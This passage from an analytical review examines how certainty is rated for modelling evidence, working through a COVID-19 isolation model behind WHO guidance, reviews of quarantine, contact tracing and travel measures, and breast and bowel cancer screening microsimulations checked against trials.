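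Gao and colleagues gave a higher rating, moderate certainty, to their estimate that patients who leave after their first negative test would isolate for 7 days on average instead of 10. This estimate doesn't depend on the reproduction number or the hospitalisation rate, so those inputs cannot lower its rating.

The average of 7 days can also be checked. Everyone isolates for five days, those still positive on day 5 stay for a sixth, those still positive on day 6 stay for a seventh, and so on up to day 10. The average is therefore 5 plus the shares still positive on days 5 to 9. The first two shares are 52.3% and 47.5%, and if the other three lie between 47.5% and 21.5%, the average is between 6.6 and 7.4 days. The equation printed in the article uses the share testing positive where it needs the share testing negative, which would give an average below three days, but the reported answer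 is right. WHO nevertheless describes the three-day reduction as very low certainty evidence, so the panel and the reviewers disagreed about the best-supported result in the study.

### What the published intervals omit

Gao and colleagues calculated their uncertainty intervals from the ranges for the reproduction number (0.72 to 1.2) and the hospitalisation rate (3.35% to 4.93%). Multiplying the positivity gap of 30.8 points by the two low values gives 74 extra hospitalisations, and multiplying it by the two high values gives 182, which match the published limits. The same method reproduces the intervals for the other groups to within one hospitalisation. The positivity figures stay fixed throughout, so the intervals appear to leave out their uncertainty.

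The table below shows results for all patients together when one input at a time varies across its 95% interval and the others stay at their best estimates.

| Input | Estimate | Interval | Extra hospitalisations per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People infected by each infectious patient | 0.96 | 0.72 to 1.2 | 92 to 153 |
| Hospitalisation rate | 4.14% | 3.35% to 4.93% | 99 to 146 |
| Positive on day 5 | 52.3% | 39.1% to 65.3% | 70 to 174 |
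| Positive on day 10 | 21.5% | 0% to 64.1% | 208 to less than 0 |

The day-10 figure is by far the most uncertain of the four. Across its interval, the number of hospitalisations under the ten-day rule alone ranges from 0 to 255, compared with the published estimate of 85. At the upper end, more patients would be positive on day 10 than on day 5, which cannot happen if people who test negative stay negative, as Gao and colleagues assumed. It is more sensible to conclude that the longer isolation could prevent anywhere from none to all of the 208 hospitalisations.

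The effect is just as large in the subgroups. For patients without symptoms, the published interval is 14 to 33 extra hospitalisations, but day-10 positivity alone could put the figure between 0 and 108. For patients with symptoms, it could put the figure between 16 and 271.

The published intervals combine the lowest reproduction number with the lowest hospitalisation rate, and the highest with the highest. Two independent inputs would seldom both be at the same extreme, so the intervals are too wide for the uncertainty they cover. Allowing for this gives a range of roughly 84 to 161, compared with the published 74 to 182. However, the published interval leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. A reader who judged imprecision from it would conclude that the extra hospitalisations are certainly well above zero, which the evidence on day 10 cannot establish.

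### Results that follow from the assumptions

Some of the model's results follow from its assumptions and would have been the same whatever the data. Gao and colleagues assumed that patients with a negative antigen test are not infectious and stay negative. Nobody released after a negative test can then infect anyone, so this strategy must lead to exactly as many hospitalisations as ten days of isolation. The article reports 85 hospitalisations and 19 deaths under both strategies and describes the results as "identical", but no evidence about testing went into them.

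Real tests miss some infections, and Gao and colleagues considered false negative rates of 20% and 33% in a sensitivity analysis. With daily testing, the chance of at least one false negative grows with each test. If an infectious patient had an independent 20% chance of a false negative each day, the chance of at least one between day 5 and day 9 would be 67%. The errors are probably not independent, since the same person may swab badly every time or carry little virus, so the true figure could be much lower, though it would still be far from zero.

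The modellers also tested 80% and 50% adherence to isolation, whereas the main analysis assumes that everyone complies, and reported that all these analyses supported their primary findings. That agreement was almost guaranteed because the model multiplies its inputs. If half of the patients told to isolate for ten days left after five, the extra hospitalisations from a five-day rule would fall from 123 to about 61. If the tests missed a third of infectious people at both time points, the figure would rise to about 183. Both changes multiply the difference between the rules by a positive number, so neither can change which rule looks safer.

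The opposite assumption, that everyone with a positive test is infectious, can be checked against attempts to grow live virus from patients' samples, which come closer to measuring infectiousness. Virus grew in samples from 37.9% of patients on day 5, based on 43 people, and from none of 11 people on day 10. Gao and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence low. The same multiplication with these figures gives about 151 hospitalisations for five days of isolation and none for ten. Older evidence on late infectiousness conflicts. A 2022 report by ECDC, the European Union's agency for infectious diseases, cites a 2020 review in which no study detected live virus beyond the ninth day of symptoms. It also cites a cohort in which 74% of patients on day 14 still had a positive PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, and laboratories grew virus from 27% of the positive samples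 taken after that day.

The results table also lists 85 hospitalisations in every row for ten days of isolation, because Gao and colleagues used the same day-10 positivity rate for patients with and without symptoms. The true rates probably differ, since patients without symptoms tested positive less often on every day from 5 to 9. If the day-10 rates were 10% without symptoms and 30% with symptoms, early release would lead to 68 and 151 extra hospitalisations, instead of 23 and 186. The harm would still be greater for patients with symptoms, but only about twice as great, compared with eight times in the published results. The very small published figure for patients without symptoms therefore depends heavily on the shared rate.

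The day from which studies start counting also matters. *Daily Rapid Antigen Exit Testing to Tailor University COVID-19 Isolation Policy*, one of the studies behind both positivity figures, counted from the day of the positive test and noted that counting from the first symptom would have given higher positivity. WHO's rule for patients with symptoms counts from the first symptom.

The reproduction number poses a deeper structural problem. It is the average number of people one person infects over the whole illness. The model applies the full 0.96 both to patients who leave isolation on day 5, who have already spent part of their infectious period at home, and to those who leave on day 10, who have spent most of it there. If patients still positive on day 5 had half of their transmission ahead of them and those still positive on day 10 had a tenth, the totals would be 104 and 9 hospitalisations.

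A second simplification has the opposite effect. The calculation counts the people whom released patients infect directly but not those infected further down the chain. At 0.96 infections per person, a full chain would add up to 24 infections per released patient instead of 0.96. At the lower limit of 0.72 it would add up to about 2.6, and at the upper limit of 1.2 it would keep growing until immunity or a change in behaviour stopped it. Many of those people would have caught the virus from somebody else anyway, so a full chain overstates the harm. The university study also notes that people released a little early may add relatively little to the total when infections are common and relatively more when they are rare.

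The last factor, the case fatality rate, has problems too. It applies only to confirmed cases, but the reproduction number counts all infections, many of which are never confirmed, so multiplying the two tends to overstate deaths. The 0.91% is also close to the ratio of all recorded deaths to all recorded cases since the pandemic began, about 6.8 million to 761 million, so it includes the years before vaccines and Omicron. *The impact of SARS-CoV-2 VOCs on clinical outcomes* summarises three reviews in which the risk or odds of death with Omicron were about a third to two-fifths of those with Delta, the variant before it. Gao and colleagues did allow for a fatality rate as low as 0.33%, which would reduce the extra deaths from 27 to about 10.

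### How close the second model came

As a further check, Gao and colleagues adapted an existing microsimulation in which the amount of virus in each patient rises and then falls. It measures virus by cycle threshold, the number of rounds of copying a PCR test needs to detect the virus, so a lower number means more virus. Each patient starts at 40 and counts as infectious below 30. In patients with symptoms, the cycle threshold is 22.3 when the amount of virus peaks. The virus persists for an average of 19.7 days in patients with symptoms and 10.9 days in those without.

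Gao and colleagues describe the microsimulation's results as similar to those of the simple model and find this somewhat reassuring. For five days of isolation, the microsimulation gave 183 to 185 extra hospitalisations and 63 to 68 extra deaths per 10,000 patients. The simple model gave 123 and 27 for all patients, so the microsimulation's figures are about 50% higher for hospitalisations and more than twice as high for deaths. Both fall outside the simple model's intervals, narrowly for hospitalisations (74 to 182) and widely for deaths (7 to 48). The main article does not specify which patients the microsimulation figures cover. If they cover patients with symptoms, the hospitalisations almost match the simple model's 186, but the deaths are still at least 50% above its 41.

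The two models also differ in their ratio of deaths to hospitalisations. The simple model has about 22 deaths for every 100 hospitalisations because it uses rates of 0.91% for death and 4.14% for hospitalisation. The microsimulation has about 35, so it cannot have applied the same two rates to the same infections. In both models, however, a five-day rule leads to more harm.

The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because the microsimulation used the same positivity data, drawn from the same review. It also took its peak virus level and duration of shedding from studies of earlier variants, since Omicron figures were not available. Neither model has been externally validated. Nobody had counted the hospital admissions that result from shorter isolation, which was the reason for building a model.

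### What the WHO panel recommended

In January 2023, WHO suggested ten days of isolation for people with symptoms and five for people without, and said either group could leave isolation earlier after a negative rapid test. MLO's *WHO updates COVID-19 guidelines on masks, treatments and patient care* describes the changes from the earlier rules, including the removal of the three extra symptom-free days. The model had not compared ten days with thirteen, so it could not inform that change.

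The panel worked from an earlier version of the calculation, which used a hospitalisation rate of 4.3% and a fatality rate of 1.05%. That version gave 19 extra hospitalisations per 1,000 patients with symptoms and 2 per 1,000 without. The interval of 14 to 24 around the first figure reflects only uncertainty in the reproduction number, although WHO labels it a 95% confidence interval. All three recommendations are conditional and are rated very low certainty.

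The panel could act on such evidence partly because its decision to treat the two groups differently did not require accurate estimates of hospitalisations. Gao and colleagues multiplied by the same reproduction number and the same hospitalisation rate in both groups, so these factors cancel out when one group's result is divided by the other's. After five days of isolation, patients with symptoms lead to 2.5 times as many hospitalisations as patients without symptoms (68.1% divided by 27.1%), and this ratio would be the same if the reproduction number were doubled or halved.

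The evidence is also better for that ratio than for the totals. Gao and colleagues compared patients with and without symptoms within the same studies, and had predicted the direction of the difference beforehand. Patients without symptoms were 0.39 times as likely to test positive on day 5 (interval 0.27 to 0.57), and the gap persisted on days 6 and 7. The researchers rated the credibility of this difference as moderate and concluded that shorter isolation very probably causes appreciably less hospitalisation when the patient has no symptoms than when the patient has them. An earlier study they cite suggests that people without symptoms may also transmit less, which would widen the gap. The comparison assumes that doctors can tell the groups apart. The panel regarded this as a large source of uncertainty, but not large enough to rule out separate advice for the two groups.

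A rating aimed at this comparison, or at a threshold, could therefore be higher than very low. For its newer advice on antibiotics, the panel set 15 hospitalisations per 1,000 patients as the smallest difference that matters. It did not apply this threshold to isolation, where the people at risk are the patients' contacts, but it gives a rough yardstick of 150 per 10,000. For patients without symptoms, the estimate is 23, and it rises only to 108 if nobody is still positive on day 10. For patients with symptoms, the estimate of 186 is above the yardstick, but the published interval starts below it, at 113. A panel using this yardstick could be fairly confident that the shorter isolation is acceptable for patients without symptoms, but much less confident that it is harmful for those with symptoms.

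The panel's remaining reasons were about values. It expected most people to want shorter isolation and gave high weight to that preference and to the social and economic benefits. It also gave high weight to possible extra transmission from patients with symptoms, despite the very low certainty of the evidence. It did not formally review the harms of isolation to mental health or income. For patients with symptoms, it considered the evidence too uncertain to justify a substantial change to the existing rule.

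Both recommendations on the length of isolation were still in force in the June 2025 guideline. Gao and colleagues called for randomised trials that count hospital admissions and deaths among contacts. The two trials they cite found that daily testing was not appreciably worse than isolation at limiting transmission, but the participants were contacts of infected people and had not tested positive. According to BMJ Best Practice, guidance on when to stop isolating varies widely by place.

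## COVID-19 quarantine and travel reviews: where a modelling study's rating starts

Gao and colleagues had built the model they were rating, so they could start from the certainty of its inputs. Most reviewers during the pandemic had to rate dozens of models that others had published in a hurry, and GRADE had no agreed starting level for these ratings. Three teams that reviewed models of quarantine, contact tracing and travel measures gave ratings from very low to high.

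The reviewers could hardly leave out modelling studies. In *Lessons learnt*, Rehfuess, Burns and colleagues (2022) describe preparing a review of measures in schools, for which they found no randomised trials. If they had accepted only trials and quasi-experimental studies, which compare groups formed without random assignment, the review would have included one study.

### Quarantine

In February 2020 WHO asked for a quick review of whether quarantine works. Quarantine here means separating healthy people who may have caught the virus. Nussbaumer-Streit, Mayr and colleagues (2020) published the review, *Quarantine alone or in combination with other public health measures*, in April and updated it in September. The first version covered 29 studies, 25 of them models. Only ten of the models concerned COVID-19, and the rest concerned SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases. *Evidence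 from Cochrane systematic reviews for controlling the dissemination of COVID-19 infection* (Flumignan, Nakano and colleagues, 2020) summarises this version and reports that quarantining contacts averted 44% to 81% of cases and 31% to 63% of deaths, both rated low certainty. Ratings across the review were low or very low. The update covered 51 studies, 43 of them models. Its ranges were wider, at 44% to 96% of cases and 31% to 76% of deaths, and the rating was still low.

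The two ends of the range for deaths are estimates of different things. The 31% matches a British model in which patients isolate and their households quarantine voluntarily for three months. The 76% matches a model of Kazakhstan that counted deaths at the peak of the outbreak, with half of the people asked to quarantine complying. Both models assumed nearly the same reproduction number, 2.4 and 2.5. In the Kazakh model, quarantine cuts infections at the peak by 96%, from 2,038,000 to 84,920, but cuts deaths by only 76%, from 15,470 to 3,750, so deaths per infected person rise almost sixfold. The lag between infections and deaths might explain this, but a rater would want to know whether it does before relying on the 76%.

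Another model compared quarantining contacts with only monitoring them for symptoms, where health workers trace 90% of contacts after a half-day delay. If an average of 4.8 days passes between one person's symptoms and those of the person they infect, quarantine lowers the reproduction number to 0.57 and the outbreak shrinks, while monitoring leaves it at 1.55 and the outbreak grows. If the gap is 7.5 days, the figures are 0.49 and 0.54, so monitoring does almost as well. The length of this gap mattered most to the choice between the two policies, so under the lowest-input rule the certainty of the evidence for it would limit the rating.

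Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues assessed each model with three questions from best-practice recommendations for transmission models. They asked whether the risk of infection in the model changes over time as the epidemic develops, whether the modellers tested the effect of uncertain inputs and assumptions, and whether the modellers estimated how much the measure would change the burden of infection. Three clear yeses meant no or minor concerns, an unclear answer meant moderate concerns, and a no meant major concerns. Of the 43 models, 13 raised no or minor concerns, 17 moderate and 13 major. The review describes no rating of separate inputs.

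The team then started the modelling evidence at high certainty and rated it down, citing the guidance by Brozek and colleagues. Under that guidance, starting at high certainty is justified only when every influential input is of high certainty.

Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues were more careful with observational studies than with models. Newer GRADE guidance allows observational studies to start at high if reviewers judge them with ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for assessing bias in non-randomised studies. The reviewers had not used ROBINS-I for most of theirs, so they started them at low. This makes sense because a high start is safe only when the assessment is thorough enough to catch the flaws. But their check on models was also abbreviated, and they started the models at high.

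None of the three questions covers the quality of the input data or whether a model's predictions came true. One model projected 7,723 confirmed cases in Wuhan by the end of January 2020 if nobody took action. The reviewers note that there were about 9,000 by then, even though the city had been under quarantine since 23 January.

The main results started at high certainty and ended at low, so the team must have deducted two levels. Cochrane's plain-language summary, *Does quarantine, alone or in combination with other public health measures*, explains that the modellers had limited data and made different assumptions about the virus, such as how quickly it would spread.

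### Contact tracing

Contact tracing means finding the people whom an infected person has met and quarantining them. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* (Juneau, Briand and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 observational and 18 modelling studies. It adopted the quarantine review's three questions and starting levels, which were high for models and low for observational studies. It rated the modelling evidence as high certainty and the observational evidence as very low. Despite this shared approach, and although at least one British model appears in both reviews, the quarantine review rated modelled results two levels lower.

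The high rating applies to the claim that contact tracing could stop the spread if it is prompt and thorough and quarantine is effective. In one model, tracing under these conditions lowers the reproduction number from 2.2 to 0.57. The claim is close to true by construction, because the virus has few people left to infect if health workers quickly find and quarantine nearly all contacts. A health department needs to know whether it can trace people that fast. Juneau and colleagues mention that the United Kingdom spent ten billion pounds on a programme that may not have worked, because it detected too few cases and people did not name all their contacts. In one of the models they included, the fullest possible tracing at the peak would reduce cases in the United States by only 10%.

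If the rating applied to the claim that tracing will work as health departments actually do it, speed and compliance would be influential inputs, and the evidence for them would limit the certainty. No other team seems to have rated the evidence on pandemic measures so generously. *The effects of public health and social measures* (Fadlallah, El-Jardali and colleagues, 2024) examined 94 reviews published up to September 2022. Sixteen had applied GRADE, and none of those found high-certainty evidence for any outcome in the overview.

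### Travel measures

Five systematic reviews of travel measures covered 135 studies in total, about two-thirds of them models, according to Grépin, Aston and Burns (2023) in *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The reviewers judged quality in several ways, including a home-made scale of low, medium and high, and GRADE combined with a second framework.

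Burns, Movsisyan and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed ratings in *International travel-related control measures to contain the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Cochrane review for WHO. It includes 49 modelling and 13 observational studies. The table shows some of the modelled results.

| Measure and outcome | Models | Modelled effect | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel restrictions: cases in the community | 13 | 1.8% to 97.8% fewer in ten models, mixed in three | Very low |
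| Travel restrictions: imported or exported cases | 9 | 18% to 99% fewer in eight models, mixed in one | Very low |
| Travel restrictions: time to outbreak | 6 | Delay of under 1 day to 85 days in four models, mixed in two | Very low |
| Symptom screening: exported cases | 1 | 82% fewer | Moderate |
| Symptom screening: share of cases detected | 4 | 0.8% to 53% | Very low |
| Quarantine: cases in the community | 3 | 450 to 64,028 fewer | Very low |
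| Quarantine: days travellers remain infectious after release | 2 | 0.1 to 2.1 fewer | Low |

The team found no validated tool for judging models, so they worked with modellers to build a tool that covers model structure, input data, validation, uncertainty and transparency. They could use it to distinguish more informative models from less informative ones. They also found that very few modellers had assessed the internal or external validity of their models.

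The review's footnotes show that ratings of modelled results started at high, since one deduction leaves a result at moderate, two at low and three at very low. The four summary tables contain 31 modelled results, of which 21 are rated very low, nine low and one moderate. For 25 of the 31, Burns and colleagues deducted a level because modellers had not reported external validation or had reported it poorly. They recorded this under indirectness, whereas Brozek and colleagues would record it under the model's credibility, but the resulting level is the same.

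The only moderate rating is for a result from a single model, in which worldwide symptom screening reduces the cases exported from China by 82%. Burns and colleagues deducted one level because only one study contributed. The model assumed that screening detects 35.7% of people with symptoms, which would not by itself remove 82% of exported cases, so something else in the model must account for much of the effect. Results from several models were rated lower, mostly because of wide ranges and missing validation in some of the studies.

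### What the travel team learned

Burns and colleagues deducted a level for imprecision in 14 of the 31 modelled results because the range of plausible effects was wide. A year later Rehfuess and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, warned against treating every wide range as imprecision. A good modelling study may produce widely different effects because it explores very different scenarios, even though the effect in each scenario is precise. A poor study may report too little for anyone to judge its precision. If one team simulates cutting flights by 10%, 50% and 90%, and another simulates only 90%, the first team's results will vary more, and a deduction for the wide range would penalise it for testing more scenarios.

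Without those 14 deductions, 11 of the 21 very low ratings would be low, and three of the nine low ratings would be moderate. Some of the deductions are still well founded. The 95% interval for the modelled 1.8% reduction in community cases runs from a 21.9% change in one direction to a 17.5% change in the other, so the estimate doesn't show whether travel restrictions help.

The choice of threshold makes the other deductions harder to defend. Rehfuess and colleagues rated certainty against the null because they regarded any reduction in infections across a population as important. In eight of nine models, the reduction in imported and exported cases was between 18% and 99%. That whole range is above zero, so its width is no reason to doubt that restrictions reduce such cases, although it would matter a great deal to a panel that required a reduction of at least half.

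The reviewers also struggled to decide which studies were about travel policy. Some modellers simulated a 90% reduction in incoming flights to represent closing a particular country's borders. Others mentioned travel restrictions in passing and simulated 10%, 50% or 70% fewer imported cases in a large imaginary area. The second group assumed the policy's effect on imported cases and calculated only what happened afterwards, so their studies are much less direct evidence about any real measure.

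Combining the results was even harder. A single study of alternating school attendance may vary the groups, the days, the level of infection in the community and the number of pupils wearing masks. The team concluded that the models differed too much for meaningful comparison, so it judged variation within each study instead. It did not downgrade any of the 31 modelled results for inconsistency, even where some models predicted a large benefit and others none. The team summarised the findings in words, and Rehfuess and colleagues consider how best to present a group of models an open question. A range of 1.8% to 97.8% combines results for different borders, dates and levels of infection, and leaves out the conditions under which each figure holds.

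Burns told Cochrane that the update had added 38 COVID-19 studies but that the overall conclusions remained largely the same.

### Scoring each part of a model

Reviewers can also rate models without a starting level. *Economic evaluation of physical activity mass media campaigns across the globe*, the review for WHO that scores five domains as poor, fair or good, covers five models of whether publicity campaigns for exercise are worth their cost. It rates three of the models low and two very low.

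The two very low ratings went to models of hypothetical campaigns. One was a New Zealand model of a campaign to promote exercise apps. The modellers took the effect of the apps from studies that often combined an app or wearable device with counselling or goal setting. Those studies lasted a median of eight weeks, but the modellers assumed that the effect on people who kept using the app would continue for a year. One of the models rated low had a similar weakness, using results from people aged 50 to 65 in a small West Virginia community to represent American adults aged 25 to 64.

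The reviewers could identify these weaknesses because they examined each model separately. However, the scheme rates each model rather than the evidence as a whole, and it has no domain for disagreement between models. The five models' results ranged from a campaign that saves money to one that costs $130,740 for each additional year of full health.

### One model under each convention

An invented example shows how much the convention matters. City officials are deciding whether to ask people who live with a flu patient to stay home for a week, and they will do so if this reduces hospital admissions by at least 10%. A transmission model predicts a 24% reduction, assuming that 60% of households comply, and the reduction is proportional to compliance. The 60% comes from a small telephone survey and is of low certainty. True compliance could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, so the reduction could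 be anywhere from 8% to 32%. The other inputs are of high certainty. The model is dynamic, its builders varied the inputs, and they reported admissions, but nobody has compared its output with a real outbreak.

The table shows the rating if reviewers deduct one level for each flaw that their method covers. The second column of ratings gives the rating if the modellers validate the model, and the third gives it if they also replace the survey with high-certainty data.

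| Convention | Weak input, no validation | Weak input, validated | Strong inputs, validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start low, then adjust | Very low | Very low | Low, unless raised |
| Start high, ask the three questions | High | High | High |
| Start high, use the travel team's tool | Low | Moderate | High |
| Start at the weakest influential input | Very low | Low | High |
| Score domains separately | Depends on how reviewers combine the scores | Depends on how reviewers combine the scores | High |

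The original model could be rated anywhere from very low to high. Two of the methods start at high but end two levels apart because the three questions don't cover either flaw. The starting level therefore matters less than whether reviewers then look for the right flaws.

Egger and colleagues, who proposed the low start, wanted models to form a third category of study beside randomised trials and observational studies. They were cautious because a model's findings are only as good as its data and assumptions. A low start would have prevented the high rating for contact tracing unless reviewers had found grounds to raise it. However, Egger and colleagues left the criteria for raising a rating to the GRADE working group, whose guidance on this is still tentative, so a strong model may remain at low. A low start also leaves only one level below it. Burns and colleagues lowered all 31 modelled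 travel results by at least one level, so starting at low would have made them all very low, and the ratings would no longer have distinguished better-supported results from worse ones.

The argument for starting modelling studies at high certainty is that reviewers should not rate evidence down merely because it comes from a model. But reviewers who start there have to find every flaw, and they may rate down too little for a serious one. For example, rating down one level for poor input data leaves the evidence at moderate certainty, even if the input that determines the result is of very low certainty.

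Starting the rating at the certainty of the weakest influential input avoids both problems and is closest to the guidance by Brozek and colleagues. Reviewers of breast cancer screening models used a version of this rule, but it takes much more work. Burns and colleagues had 49 models to assess during a pandemic, and they judged input data as one part of a wider assessment of each model. Their published deductions therefore do not show what the ratings would have been under this rule.

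## Breast and bowel cancer screening: several simulations of one question

Modellers deliberately simulate the same policy with several models most often in cancer screening, and some have later compared their predictions with the results of randomised trials. Raters can learn from these studies how much weight to give agreement between models, and what comparing predictions with real events can reveal that assessing the inputs cannot.

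### How a screening microsimulation works

MISCAN-Colon, a bowel cancer model developed at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, is a typical example. Harlass, van Duuren and colleagues (2025) describe it in *MIcrosimulation SCreening ANalysis Colorectal Cancer Model (MISCAN-Colon)*. Its demography part gives each simulated person a date of birth and a date of death from causes other than bowel cancer. Its natural history part gives some people adenomas, growths in the bowel lining that can turn into cancer. The number of adenomas depends on age and on a personal level of risk drawn at random, and most people get none. Some adenomas grow and become a cancer without symptoms, which passes through its stages until symptoms lead the person to see a doctor. Survival then depends on the person's age and on the stage and location of the cancer, and the program keeps whichever date of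 death comes first.

The screening part of the model adds a test to the same simulated lives. Suppose a simulated man develops an adenoma at 52, has cancer by 60, notices symptoms at 64 and dies at 67, but would have lived to 81 without the cancer. If a test at 58 finds the adenoma and it is removed, he lives 14 years longer. The test may miss the adenoma, which is more likely if it is small, or may not reach that part of the bowel.

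Much of this process can't be observed in patients. Harlass and colleagues take some inputs directly from data, such as life tables, survival and the accuracy of tests. They calibrate others, such as the probability that an adenoma will ever progress. They have little or no data for a third group, which includes how long a growth stays in each stage before symptoms. Buskermolen, Gini and Naber (2018) point out in *Modeling in colorectal cancer screening* that nobody can ethically watch an adenoma to see how long it takes to cause symptoms, because doctors remove the ones they find.

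Modellers even disagree about whether adenomas can shrink. When the MISCAN team simulated a large US study of adenoma patients, they could explain its results only by assuming that some adenomas regressed. Another bowel cancer model, CRC-SPIN, assumes that none do, according to the *Colorectal Cancer Combined Model Profile* (2025) from the Cancer Intervention and Surveillance Modeling Network (CISNET), a group of modelling teams funded by the US National Cancer Institute.

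### Mammograms every one, two or three years

Breast cancer models work in the same way, with mammograms in place of bowel examinations. *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening* reviewed the evidence on how often women at average risk should have a mammogram, for the European Commission's breast cancer initiative. The reviewers found one randomised trial, 13 observational studies and 11 modelling studies. They accepted only models that assumed every woman attends every screening.

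The table shows the modelled results for women aged 50 to 69, per 100,000 women screened, compared with screening every two years.

| Outcome | Screening every year | Screening every three years |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths averted | 165 to 220 more | 29 to 120 fewer |
| Years of full health gained | 500 to 2,100 more | 328 to 1,200 fewer |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 295 more | 109 fewer |
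| False positive results | 13,567 to 63,300 more | 4,787 to 19,600 fewer |
| Biopsies that find no cancer | 968 to 4,900 more | 300 to 1,300 fewer |
| Cancers caused by radiation | 13 to 22 more | No estimate |

Overdiagnosed cancers are those that would never have caused trouble if screening had not found them. Two entries correct apparent errors in the published table. The published upper limit for the additional deaths averted by annual rather than biennial screening is 205, but a Canadian model in the same review has 740 deaths averted with annual screening and 520 with biennial, a difference of 220. The published lower limit for biopsies, 295, seems to have been copied from the overdiagnosis row, and figures elsewhere in the table imply 968.

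In all the models, annual screening averts more deaths and causes more harm, but the ratio of harm to benefit varies. Each additional death averted comes with about 60 to 380 additional false positives, depending on which ends of the ranges one combines. Estimates of overdiagnosis also vary widely. A Spanish model estimates 609 overdiagnosed cancers per 100,000 women with biennial screening from 50 to 69, while a set of US models estimates 2,000 with biennial screening from 50 to 74, for women of one breast density. The extra five years explain some of the gap. But modellers also have to assume how many cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) would never spread, and there is no accepted method for measuring that.

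The estimated benefit of annual screening is smaller for younger women, at 30 to 51 more deaths averted per 100,000 women aged 45 to 49. For women aged 70 to 74, the estimates range from 3 fewer to 10 more deaths averted. The reviewers concluded that the balance probably favours screening every two years from age 50 to 69.

### One rating for every outcome

Every modelled outcome started at low certainty, the level of its weakest main input. One weak input was the sensitivity of mammography, the share of cancers it detects. Many models took it from US registries that covered a wider age range than the question did and followed women for only a year after the test. Another was the effectiveness of treatment, which came from a pooled analysis whose studies nobody had formally assessed for risk of bias.

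The reviewers then lowered the rating, partly because the papers poorly reported how the models were built and partly because the US data may not apply to Europe. They rated certainty very low for all 19 combinations of outcome and age group in the table of modelled results. A footnote describes the certainty of the inputs as "low to very low", so strictly applying the lowest-input rule might have put some outcomes at very low from the start.

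The reviewers complained that several modelling studies reported little formal sensitivity analysis, so they had to decide for themselves which inputs were "main". This may be why false positives and deaths averted have the same rating, although only the estimate of deaths averted depends heavily on how fast tumours grow.

The uniform rating also hides which findings are fairly secure. The reviewers rated their certainty that each effect lies in a particular size range, from trivial to large. If they had instead rated the claim that annual screening causes more false positives than biennial screening, very low certainty would be hard to defend, because doubling the number of tests almost has to increase false positives. In US registry data, 54% of women screened every year had at least one false positive over ten years, compared with 34% of those screened every two years.

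In the Spanish model, annual screening at ages 45 to 49 averted 19 fewer deaths per 100,000 than biennial screening. The reviewers omitted this result from the comparison because it contradicted the other models, but they kept the same model's figures for triennial screening, for which they had no other source. Brozek and colleagues want exclusion criteria set before the search to prevent this kind of choice.

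The odd figure may be correct. No study reported it directly, so the reviewers took the deaths averted by screening from age 45 to 69 and subtracted those averted by screening from 50 to 69. The difference is what an earlier start adds to a programme that continues for another 20 years. Annual screening from 50 would catch many of the tumours that began in the late forties, so starting at 45 could add less to annual screening than to biennial screening.

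### How much agreement is worth

The 11 modelling studies are less independent than they seem. Six used CISNET models, and the model from Wisconsin and Harvard appears in five of those, including both Canadian cost and outcome studies. Six of the 11, including a German study that used a model from outside CISNET, took the accuracy of mammography from the same US registries. According to *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented*, CISNET teams normally develop their models of a cancer independently but use common data inputs.

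Common inputs are useful because any difference between the models' results must then come from their structure or calibration. But agreement between the models does not show whether the inputs are right. Suppose that an overstated sensitivity makes the output of six models 10% too high, and that each model's own structure adds an independent error of around 10%. Averaging the six outputs reduces the independent error to about 4% but leaves the shared 10% error unchanged. The spread between the outputs reflects only the independent errors, so a reader who takes it as the total uncertainty will miss the shared error.

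The estimates of deaths averted at ages 50 to 69 are stronger evidence because they come from three quite different models. The Canadian study simulated individual women, the Japanese study moved groups of women between states of health, and the Spanish study used probability equations. The Japanese and Spanish studies also used their own values for sensitivity. Estimates of deaths averted by biennial screening range from 426 to 705, but the additional number averted by annual screening is between 165 and 220 in all three. All three still assume perfect attendance.

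In the HIV Modelling Consortium's comparison, which Eaton and colleagues published in 2012, the models diverged mainly over the long term. Egger and colleagues give reasons for this beyond the structural choices described earlier. The long-term effect of treatment was smaller in models that assumed that treated people remain relatively infectious, or that untreated people with advanced disease account for few infections. It was also smaller when modellers compared treatment with a scenario that already included HIV counselling and testing. Small differences in such assumptions have little effect in the first few years, when every model is still close to the epidemic it was fitted to, but their effect grows afterwards. This matters for screening, where decisions usually depend on effects decades away.

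### Three bowel cancer models against a trial

The breast screening review also includes a trial that assigned 99,389 British women aged 50 to 62 to a mammogram every year or every three years. The relative risk of dying from breast cancer with annual screening was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. The trial's result cannot be compared directly with the models' results, because the trial tested only three annual screenings and about three-quarters of the women attended, whereas the models cover 20 years of perfect attendance. To compare them, a modeller would have to simulate the trial itself.

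In *Validation of models used to inform colorectal cancer screening guidelines*, Rutter, Knudsen and colleagues (2016) used three CISNET models of bowel cancer, MISCAN-Colon, SimCRC and CRC-SPIN, to simulate the UK Flexible Sigmoidoscopy Screening Trial. The trial offered adults aged 55 to 64 a single examination of the lower bowel with a flexible camera. The UK had no bowel screening programme at the time, so the control group shows what happens without screening.

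All three models predicted a ten-year hazard ratio for death from bowel cancer that fell within the trial's interval. This ratio, which compares the death rate with screening to the rate without it, was 0.56 in the trial, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.69. The models predicted 0.56, 0.63 and 0.68.

MISCAN-Colon predicted a smaller reduction in new cancers than the trial found, while the other two models predicted it accurately. The models differed mainly in dwell time, the average time from the start of an adenoma to a cancer with symptoms. It was 25.8 years in CRC-SPIN and 25.2 in SimCRC, but 10.6 in MISCAN-Colon.

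The shorter the dwell time, the sooner the benefit of a single examination wears off. Suppose a person examined at 60 would otherwise develop symptoms at 72. If the dwell time is 25 years, the adenoma began at 47 and the examination can find it, but if it is 10.6 years, the adenoma began at about 61, after the examination. In a model where every adenoma took exactly 10.6 years, a single examination could prevent no cancers that would appear more than 10.6 years later. Real times vary around the average, so in MISCAN-Colon the screened group's cancer rate climbed back towards the control group's gradually, but still faster than in the trial. Someone relying on the model would have underestimated how long one examination protects and might have recommended testing too often. Deaths were a weaker test of the dwell time, probably because most people who die of bowel cancer within ten years of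 the examination already had a growth when they were examined.

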